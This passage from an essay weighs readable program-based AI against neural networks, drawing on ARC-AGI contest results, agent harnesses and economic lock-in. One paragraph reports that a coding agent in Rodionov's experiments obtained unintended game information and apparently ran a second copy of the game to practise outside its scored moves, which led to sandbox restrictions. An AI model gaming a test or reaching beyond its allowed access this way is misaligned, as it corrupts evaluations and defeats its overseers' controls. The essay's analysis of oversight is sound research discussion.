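Segerie and Gédéon have some evidence that concepts can be recovered from networks. Researchers extracted superhuman chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so people can understand at least some of what a network learns. Segerie and Gédéon admit that somebody would still have to turn these concepts into code. A grandmaster also adds a new idea to a great deal of existing judgement, and a program would need code for that judgement too.

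Segerie and Gédéon's more interesting argument is that AI could remove a limit that hand-built systems have always faced, the number of experts available. They estimate that IBM's question-answering system Watson took about 100 person-years of work, and cite a forecast that the developer of a language model in 2030 could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of work. If machines write the rules, the supply of rules grows with computation, and a large part of Sutton's explanation no longer applies.

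In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether millions of AI researchers, whose number would grow with computing power, could make hand-crafted solutions worthwhile. Sutton objected that Patel was assuming general AI already exists, and that AI researchers below superhuman level would have no superhuman knowledge to pass on. He pointed out that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience.

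That reply is convincing for Go, where a program can play itself millions of times and always finds out who won, but less so for a town's water supply, where people don't want a controller to learn about burst pipes by experience. Sutton also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years.

If Sutton is right that the world's complexity is endless, a program that captures enough of it will be gigantic. Machines could write such a program quickly, but people could not review it all. A program small enough for people to understand is the most vulnerable to the bitter lesson, and one large enough to avoid that objection may be as hard to oversee as a neural network. Proofs could make oversight easier, but only for properties that someone manages to specify.

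### Whether networks can reason without symbols

Belle and Marcus argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need", which is related to Sutton's, though they don't mention him. They argue that neural networks are unreliable at planning and multi-step reasoning, and cite studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at these tasks. This evidence is now outdated. By the time Patel interviewed Sutton, language models had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, and they have improved greatly since.

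Belle and Marcus's positive examples don't contradict Sutton either. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to guide a search through formal proofs, which the Lean proof checker verifies. It combines learning and search with fixed rules for judging correctness. Belle and Marcus also concede that a purely expert-driven approach is unlikely to succeed with high-dimensional data such as images. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2^256 possible versions, far too many to list.

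Advocates of program-based architectures have a stronger case on guarantees. A network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it may give some probability to one that breaks a rule. More computation can make such failures rarer, but it doesn't prove that they can't happen. The bitter lesson is about performance, so it doesn't address this point. It only suggests that guarantees will have to come from checks around a strong network, since few developers will accept a weak one.

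In April 2026 Marcus went further and claimed vindication, citing Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much like the if–then programs of classical AI. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

The component belongs to the harness, the ordinary software that manages a model's memory, tools and steps. The leak doesn't show whether the harness or the model deserves the credit. Finding out would require running an old model in the new harness and a new model in the old one. Marcus shows that a leading company finds hand-written code useful, which Sutton's essay allows for in the short term. Marcus also calls the code a mess, and its twelve levels of nesting would make it hard to review for safety.

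### Where data or computation runs short

Sutton's argument depends on computation continuing to get cheaper and on developers having useful ways to use more of it. In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues doubt that this can continue. They warn that developers may run out of training data, and they compare the energy use of neural networks and brains. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in 18 years, while training the language model GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times as much.

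The comparison shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but not that symbols make it efficient, because a brain is hardly a readable program.

Velasquez and colleagues offer AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as a counterexample to the bitter lesson. It began by learning from 987,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, and without that data it did worse than human amateurs. They grant that with enough training time it might have found strong strategies on its own. The example also gives little support to program-based AI, because AlphaStar absorbed human knowledge by training a network on recordings, not from strategies written down as rules. It supports learning from people, which language models also do.

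Their results from physics are stronger. One system that predicts how an off-road vehicle will move combines small networks with equations for the conservation of energy and similar laws. It matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. With more training it did 46% better. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, found that a pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of objects in a scene with 99% accuracy. Her system needed a tenth of that because it used a symbolic algorithm to reason about positions.

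Built-in knowledge probably lasts when it is exact. More data won't improve on the conservation of energy the way it improved on hand-written image features, which were crude human approximations. Sutton's own account of computer vision is consistent with this, since modern networks kept convolution. So the reply works for vehicles, pumps and other machines with well-understood physics, and for small devices that can't run a large model. It doesn't apply to customer service or scientific research, where nobody has the equations.

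Velasquez and colleagues see symbols and scaling as complementary. They compare a symbolic rule to telling a child to "carry the 1", which helps the child learn addition and then generalise. Sutton agrees that nothing rules out such a combination in principle, but he told Patel that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, and guessed that researchers become psychologically attached to that approach. In November 2025 he told Nature that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element to today's AI is "probably a mistake". Stockfish is a difficult case for him because its developers have combined hand-written search with a learned evaluator since 2020 and keep improving both.

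### Sutton's doubts about language models

Companies often cite the bitter lesson to justify building ever larger language models, but Sutton isn't sure these models are an example of it. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but also build in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and would count that as another instance of the lesson.

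This does not support program-based AI. In the same interview, Sutton said that search and learning had "just totally won" against symbolic methods, settling the biggest question from the early days of the field. The successor to language models that he has in mind would also be harder to oversee. It would have goals and keep learning while people used it, so its behaviour could change after any test or audit, whereas a finished program's would not.

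## How program-based systems have performed since 2024

Sutton's lesson is a forecast, but contests since 2024 have produced results that compare program-based systems with neural networks. Those results depend on how much of the system is a program. A recent system with no neural network solves about one puzzle in eight on a test where the leading entry now solves nine in ten. Systems in which a neural network writes the programs close most of that gap, and on some tasks they beat neural networks alone.

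Much of the evidence comes from the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet designed. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an ARC-AGI-2 solver gets two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has published 120 evaluation tasks and keeps another 240 hidden, 120 of them "semi-private" and 120 private. Scores on the hidden tasks are better evidence, because developers can study the public ones, which may also have been in language models' training data.

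### Solving puzzles without a neural network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wanted to see how far AI could get on these puzzles without deep learning. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, meaning the one that gives the shortest description that accounts for them.

Suppose a puzzle has three examples, each with a 10-by-10 output, and the rule is to mirror the input and then draw a red border. In a simplified version of the idea, each symbol in a program counts as one unit, and so does each cell that the program gets wrong:

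| Description | Symbols | Wrong cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every cell | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| `mirror(grid)` | 2 | 108 | 110 |
| `border(mirror(grid), red)` | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The half-right program in the second row already beats the list easily, so a search can find it first and then improve it. A test that accepts only perfect answers would give that program no credit. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps many candidate programs, makes altered copies and retains the better ones. Pattern-matchers based on concepts that nearly everyone shares, such as movement and counting, guide the search toward likely programs.

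AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost $0.000035. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, spent $0.20 per task according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot. NVARC is a neural network with about 4 billion parameters that trains further on each puzzle's own examples before it answers.

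Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC. AlexNot can process all 240 hidden tasks on the contest's computers in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the 12-hour limit for NVARC. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won the contest with 24.03%, so AlexNot seems to have added 7.5 points, though the two scores may come from different hidden tasks.

A person can read the program that produced each of AlexNot's grids, but NVARC's answers come straight from its weights, so a safety argument for the combined system could cover only AlexNot's share of the answers. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and don't think AI research should return to purely symbolic systems.

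Their method may be more useful for world models than for puzzles. A variant called AlexNot-ODE recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. The pump's engineers similarly need a readable equation for how fast pressure rises. A tool that proposes one from sensor records would save them work even if a neural network ran the pump.

### Programs that a neural network writes in advance

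AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system whose scheduling rule runs in Google's data centres, starts from a working program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the next round builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and found a better one in about a fifth.

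The scheduling rule is the clearest case of a program beating a neural network at a practical task. Google had also tried deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, and the developers reported that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to read, so the safety benefit required no loss of performance. Scheduling suits programs, though, because the inputs are already numbers and a simulator can score every candidate.

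SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, uses the same division of labour for ARC puzzles. A language model writes Python programs for a puzzle, a search refines them, and the model then trains on the records of that search. A program that fails its own puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, one whose outputs match what the program produces, so failed programs also become training examples. When ARC Prize gave the paper an award, it reported that SOAR solved up to 52% of the original ARC-AGI-1 tasks using open models.

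The method did not carry over to ARC-AGI-2. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that two people spent about three months extending it and scored 1.67% on the semi-private tasks. The design of the newer puzzles is one likely reason. According to Case and Danger, ARC-AGI-2 left out everything that brute-force search could solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more hidden rules. Each extra rule makes the program longer and therefore much harder to find.

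Other teams got further in 2025 by using a stronger model in the search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two results from the foundation's own runs on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Eric Pang's system, in which a language model evolves a growing library of Python programs, scored 26.0% for $476. Jeremy Berman's system evolves instructions in plain language and scored 29.4% for $3,648. Berman had evolved Python code for ARC-AGI-1 the year before.

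Pang's programs scored 3.4 points lower than plain-language instructions and cost about an eighth as much to find. This comparison comes close to directly measuring how much performance the safer approach gives up. The programs give stronger assurance because a computer executes a Python program exactly as written, whereas a language model has to interpret plain-language instructions each time and may not follow them.

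This kind of search is hard to do without the neural network. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a contest pipeline in which a language model writes programs for up to 60% of the available time and a genetic search then improves them. In control tests that started from random programs instead, the search never found one that fit all of a puzzle's examples, although the test set-up changed during development.

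### Writing down the rules of an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours, can choose from up to seven actions, and must discover what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first try. A system that finishes every level in no more actions than they did gets 100%.

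Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness in which a language model writes what it learns about a game as a program. The process repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next screen.
2. The harness replays every move so far through the program and lists the wrong predictions, which the model uses to revise it.
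3. The harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches a target the model has chosen. This uses up no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the model.

The rules that the model writes can be short. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms, it discovered after about 2,600 moves that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. A rule like that could look as follows:

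```
def slide(position, direction, ice, blocked):
    while position + direction not in blocked:
        position = position + direction
        if position not in ice:
            break
    return position
```

About 25,000 moves later, the model encountered ice in a different room. It added the new room's layout to the program, and a search found a 38-move route on which every prediction was correct. After about 20,000 moves, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the harness that kept its knowledge as prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

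Schema raised scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games for every model that the group tried:

| Model | Its ordinary coding agent | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

The 99% score belongs to Claude models. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.33% on the same games in ARC Prize's own harness. The 95.35% is on the high side because they reran games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% without Schema. Both of the group's reports test Schema only on public games, so they don't show how much of its gain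 would carry over to hidden ones.

Schema has two of the three parts of a guaranteed safe AI system, a world model in readable code and a monitor that compares the model with events. It lacks the third, a specification that limits the targets the network picks. The monitor does help. In one game, a version of Schema without it treated refuelling stations as reusable, carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. But even the full system drops a plan only after a prediction has failed. That is soon enough in a game, but if the pump's controller learned about slamming valves this way, the pipe might already have burst.

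### How much the program contributed

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games to find out which parts mattered. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% with prose in place of the program and 52.4% without the move-by-move check, the largest drop. Without that check, 58% of actions came after a prediction had already failed within the same plan.

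In a puzzle where pieces had to connect without overlapping, the version with prose kept revisiting the connection rules and needed 1,219 actions, while the full system listed the possible arrangements in code and needed 279. The experiment suggests that an explicit program adds about 14 points on hard games, at least with that model.

A more careful comparison, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It gave the same coding agent different instructions. One version kept only a written description of each game. Another also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. A third had to simplify its program regularly and check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly. All versions could write and run throwaway code.

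| Model and effort | Description only | With a program | With a checked program | Tokens used by the checked version, relative to description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39.2% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | Not run | 99.0% | 2.8 times |
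| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | Not run | 98.8% | 3.4 times |

An unchecked program lowered the score in three of four settings. The checked program scored highest in all four, though often narrowly, and needed about two to three times the computation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the checked and description-only versions ran on slightly updated software. Rodionov ran each condition only once per game, so the small differences mean little.

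The description-only result for GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the case for Schema. Zeng and colleagues measured the same model at 62.3% in OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, and Rodionov got 96.0% from that agent without requiring a simulator. But his harness prompted the model to keep a written account of the rules, analyse each failure, and look for missed evidence when stuck. Good prompting and note-keeping may therefore explain much of the gain that seems, from Schema's table, to come from programs. The two groups used different software versions and limits, so a direct comparison would be needed to determine how much.

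Programs can also be useful without describing the game. PRO-LONG, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, keeps a complete log of what the model saw and did and lets the model search it with code. Strands Agents cites the group's finding that this used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than Schema and a similar harness, for similar scores. But PRO-LONG is less transparent, because a reader of its code would learn what the model looked up but not what it believes about the game's rules.

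Rodionov's early experiments also show what can go wrong when a network chooses which programs to run. The agent could find out the game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practise in without using up scored moves. He documented one clear case of unintended access to information and one apparent case of the agent practising in a second copy. He then moved the agent to an isolated environment, blocked general internet access and made the server refuse a second copy.

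Those defences are ordinary code between the neural network and the world, and a safety argument could rely on them whatever the agent writes. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for NOOA, a harness that raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on the public games. NOOA runs each piece of agent-written code in a process with no network connection, limited memory and a time limit. NOOA's developers still had to think of each restriction in advance, whereas Rodionov thought of his only after his agent had got around the rules.

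### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combined a language model with a program that applies fixed rules of deduction. Whenever the program ran out of new conclusions, the model suggested an extra point or line, and the program tried again. On 30 olympiad geometry problems, the program alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25, roughly as many as an average gold medallist would solve.

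AlphaProof followed in July 2024. Its network searches for proofs that pass Lean's checks. People translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean for it. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

A year later, language models reached gold-medal scores in that contest without the symbolic part. They wrote ordinary proofs in English within the time limit, and people graded the answers.

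General models have since solved problems far harder than those in olympiads. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) lists two larger results that ARC Prize's organisers singled out: OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Unlike AlphaProof, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude was built around a proof checker.

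This weakens the claim that neural networks need symbolic machinery to reason well, but it doesn't make the checkers less useful. Anyone can run the same check on a general model's proof once a person or model has written it in Lean. The safety argument depends on the checker and, as with the pump, on a formal statement that means what people think it means. An English proof can't be checked this way, so its reliability depends on how carefully people read it.

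Mathematics also makes specification unusually easy. A conjecture is already a precise statement, whereas nobody has a comparably precise definition of good customer service. Organisers of the ARC Prize described AI as succeeding on open problems "once they are formalised", in Faisal's words.

### The ARC Prize results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the threshold for the contest's grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The evaluation ran offline, so no entry could send its puzzles to a company's most powerful model (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

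Advocates of program-based AI can't yet cite that result as evidence for their approach. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" without saying how much each contributed, and neither he nor EconoTimes describes how Chen's system works. Test-time adaptation usually means training a neural network further on the puzzle it is solving, which is how NVARC won in 2025. The winning code is open source, so researchers can measure how many of its answers come from a human-readable program.

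The contest's computing limits allow extensive use of neural networks. Entries get four graphics processors and 12 hours for both hidden sets together. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that a language model with 27 billion parameters can generate about 21 million tokens in that time. That is about 62,000 for each test grid, enough for a long chain of reasoning. Small networks also do well. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC achieved together.

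On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. ARC Prize also tests commercial models, and there the outcome depended mostly on the harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form the tester cannot read, and condenses long conversations.

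That makes the comparison a rough test of how requiring readable memory affects performance and cost. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with its own notes, which a tester can read, and 98.6% with the opaque memory. The run with opaque memory was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098, because the model needed fewer actions.

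Schema suggests that readable code might recover most of that loss, and running it on the semi-private games would test the idea. Even then, the network's reasoning while it wrote the code would stay hidden. The model's provider may be able to read the opaque memory, in which case the loss of transparency mostly affects outsiders.

ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games without being required to. The model wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state. These notes give a reader some idea of what the model believes, but no program runs them or checks their predictions against the game, and the model can act against them.

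### How far the scores measure a safety cost

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, which make Schema look impressive by comparison, were partly due to the test set-up. OpenAI found that two general settings, which retain the model's reasoning and condense its history, tripled the score. NVIDIA says that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. Comparing a program-based harness with a bare model therefore measures the effects of memory, prompts and tools as well as programs.

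According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer as fair help, but rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format. A test with Duke University that The Decoder describes gives some support to his concern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

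A harness like Schema, which contains no rules for particular games, should transfer better than that, and its results on MazeBench and text-based games support this. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, where players must discover hidden rules by experiment, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 with Schema and 11 without it. Across all effort levels, each completed level cost about 15% less with Schema. Here too, writing explicit programs seems to have saved money instead of adding to the cost of safety.

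Explicit programs do not guarantee a high score, however. On ARC Prize's community leaderboard, ARC-AGI-3 entries that build executable models or readable Python rules score from 19.8% to 100%. The entries use different language models, and teams report their own scores on the public games, so the leaderboard can't show how much each design contributed.

All of these tests also favour programs. An ARC puzzle has a short, exact rule by design, and its input is a grid of symbols, so solving it doesn't require recognising a face or reading a dial. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, and a proof checker needs a formal statement. Researchers choose such tasks because a computer can grade them, and program search depends on that grading. Rodionov warns that his results may not hold in longer, noisier or less structured environments. MazeBench, the longest of these tests at 27,819 moves, is still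 a game with fixed rules.

These contests give no estimate of how much performance would be lost by choosing program-based systems for safety in open-ended work, such as handling a complaint or planning a research project. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, which may be closer to this kind of work.

The contests also measure only capability. None tested whether a person who read the winning programs could predict what the system would do next or would notice a harmful line. Someone could test this by planting faults in some of the programs that Schema's models have already written and counting how many of the faults reviewers find.

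## How a technology becomes locked in and what has shifted one

A design can do well in contests and still find few users, because people choosing a technology also consider what others have chosen. A popular technology has more trained engineers, cheaper parts and fewer undiscovered faults. If it gets far enough ahead, it can stay dominant even when a rival would have served people better, which economists call lock-in. If neural networks have reached that point, steering AI toward programs would be far harder now than it would have been twenty years ago.

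### Why the price of switching grows

The standard account comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined people replacing worn-out machines one at a time, each choosing between two new technologies. Everyone takes whichever has the higher payoff on the day:

```
payoff = merit + bonus × number of earlier adopters
```

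Suppose towns are replacing old pump controllers. A network controller is worth $50,000 to the first town that buys one, and a program is worth $60,000. Each sale of either type adds $1,000 to its value for the next buyer, because the supplier has fixed more faults and more mechanics know the product. If both reached the market together, every town would buy the program. But if the network came first and 50 towns already have it, it is worth $100,000 to the next town, compared with $60,000 for the program. That town therefore buys the network too, which widens its lead.

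A government that wants towns to choose programs has to pay that town the $40,000 difference. Each town that accepts makes a program worth $1,000 more to the next, so the subsidy can shrink by $1,000 each time until towns choose programs without one.

| Network's head start | Subsidy for the next town | Towns to subsidise | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 towns | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 20 towns | $10,000 | 10 | $55,000 |
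| 50 towns | $40,000 | 40 | $820,000 |
| 100 towns | $90,000 | 90 | $4,095,000 |

Doubling the head start from 50 towns to 100 makes the policy five times as expensive. If the gap is $40,000, a subsidy of $39,000 achieves nothing, because the next town still buys the network and the gap grows. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't revive a technology that has been shut out, while large ones drive the leader out instead. He thought a government with a clear favourite should act at the outset, but warned that nobody may know then which technology will turn out best.

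In his full model, buyers have different tastes and arrive in random order. Suppose half the towns value programs $10,000 more than networks, and the other half the reverse. The lead then shifts at random until a run of similar buyers puts one technology more than ten towns ahead. At that point even the towns that dislike it start buying it, and it is locked in. An observer who knew every cost and preference still couldn't have predicted the winner. Stronger preferences improve a technology's odds. If the towns that like programs cared three times as much as the others, programs would win about three times in four. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that sensible guesses about what other people will choose can make lock-in worse.

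Technology companies have put the theory to use. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Eric Schmidt said that Sun Microsystems, where he was chief technology officer, based its launch of the programming language Java on Arthur's ideas.

Lock-in isn't inevitable. Two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the bonus from wider adoption levels off after a while, or if they suit different jobs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle more grades of cotton. Program-based controllers for pumps, aircraft and railway signals could survive in the same way, whatever happens to chatbots.

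### The hardware lottery

Computer chips are probably the largest part of the bonus in AI. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example of an idea held back by hardware is the neural network. Researchers had invented most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, some of them more than once. But ordinary processors handled instructions mostly one after another and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory, which made them bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, the main computation in a neural network. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, were good at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year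 later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Symbolic AI, the mainstream approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, benefited from the programming languages of the time. Its if–then rules were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the two languages that AI students had to learn. There was no convenient language for building neural networks until the 1990s.

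AI chips now favour standard neural networks over other designs. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore designed for methods that already had customers. That market has since grown, and the reported data-centre revenue of NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, rose from about $3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2020 to about $115 billion in the year ending in January 2025.

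The other parts of the bonus also grow with use. Engineers learn the tools that employers ask for, developers put the most work into software libraries for the most popular chips, and a chatbot's conversations with users can become training data for the next chatbot.

### Whether program search escapes

A finished program doesn't need any of this. The pump controller runs on a processor that costs almost nothing, and AlexNot needed only ordinary processors for its puzzles. Ordinary processors also have a huge market outside AI, so the hardware for program-based AI gets faster and cheaper without AI developers having to fund the improvements.

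The search for a program is hard to divide among thousands of processors that all do the same arithmetic at once, because a search tree branches unpredictably. But the neural networks that guide the successful searches run on the same chips as every other network. Systems like AlphaEvolve and Schema therefore benefit from the same hardware, improve as language models improve, and need no separate industry behind them. They also depend on the networks that advocates of steering want people to move away from.

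Lock-in is hardest to overcome for AI that uses no neural network and for unusual architectures that would need new chips. It is a much smaller obstacle to having a neural network write programs that then run without the network.

### The Navy's reactor

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, studied them as a case of lock-in. He wrote that light water was considered inferior to other reactor types, and traced its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, was launched in 1954. By the time electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water had a long head start.

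Manufacturers then added to it. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes 14 "turnkey" plants that two companies built at fixed prices, with heavy losses for both. The low prices and optimism about economies of scale persuaded many utilities to order more plants without a fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of the plants operating today before anyone had real figures for what the earliest ones cost to build and run.

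The American government controlled the first large purchases and much of the research, and it acted before a civilian market existed. Some other countries chose differently. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. France built several, then switched to light water around 1970.

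The US Navy paid for a compact reactor to power its submarines, and that spending unintentionally determined which design most of the world's nuclear power stations would use. People who bought graphics cards to play games had a similar effect on AI, because they funded the development of hardware that turned out to suit neural networks. A government that wanted to steer AI toward program-based designs in this way is too late for chatbots but might still be early enough for newer uses, such as the software that will control household robots.

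Nobody built nearly as many of the rival reactors, so the claim that they were better rests largely on engineers' estimates, which weakens the case.

### Japan's bet on logic programming

Japan made the largest attempt so far to steer computing toward explicit reasoning. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up an institute called ICOT to build a "fifth generation" of computers. These computers would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and a logic programming language would link their hardware and software. In such a language, a programmer states facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows. The goal was a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second (Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*).

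MITI paid for the entire Fifth Generation project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. At its height, the project had 90 researchers at ICOT and about 500 people at contracted companies.

The project produced working machines and good research. Its theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and later settled some open problems in algebra. But a committee that MITI organised judged the results too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Uchida (1994) adds in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that hardly anyone else used the results partly because all the major software ran only on ICOT's own machines. The annual budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993, and the ministry gave the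 software away.

Meanwhile, ordinary computers had caught up, and program-based AI turned out not to need its own chips. ICOT's first specialized workstation made about 35,000 inferences per second and its second about 330,000, according to JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993). In late 1993, ICOT released a system that translated its logic programs into the common language C and made 2 million inferences per second on a standard workstation. The two measurements used different logic languages, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

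Outside reviewers had expected this. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, noted that the industry had been moving from special to general-purpose hardware since 1985 and that ICOT was not flexible enough to follow. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blamed a ten-year plan with fixed phases and hardware deliverables, which suited industrial development better than basic research. According to Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), most foreign researchers considered the vision of logic programming a great success and the uncompetitive hardware the main failure.

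MITI controlled the budget, the institute and the choice of programming language, but not what Japanese manufacturers sold, even though they lent the project staff. It had no influence over American chip makers, and rivals abroad could ignore its technical direction.

In the pump example, suppose that for every town that accepts a subsidy for programs, two towns in other countries buy networks, and that everybody benefits from their experience. The networks' head start then grows by one town with each subsidy, so the government pays $40,000, then $41,000, then $42,000, and never reaches the point where it can stop.

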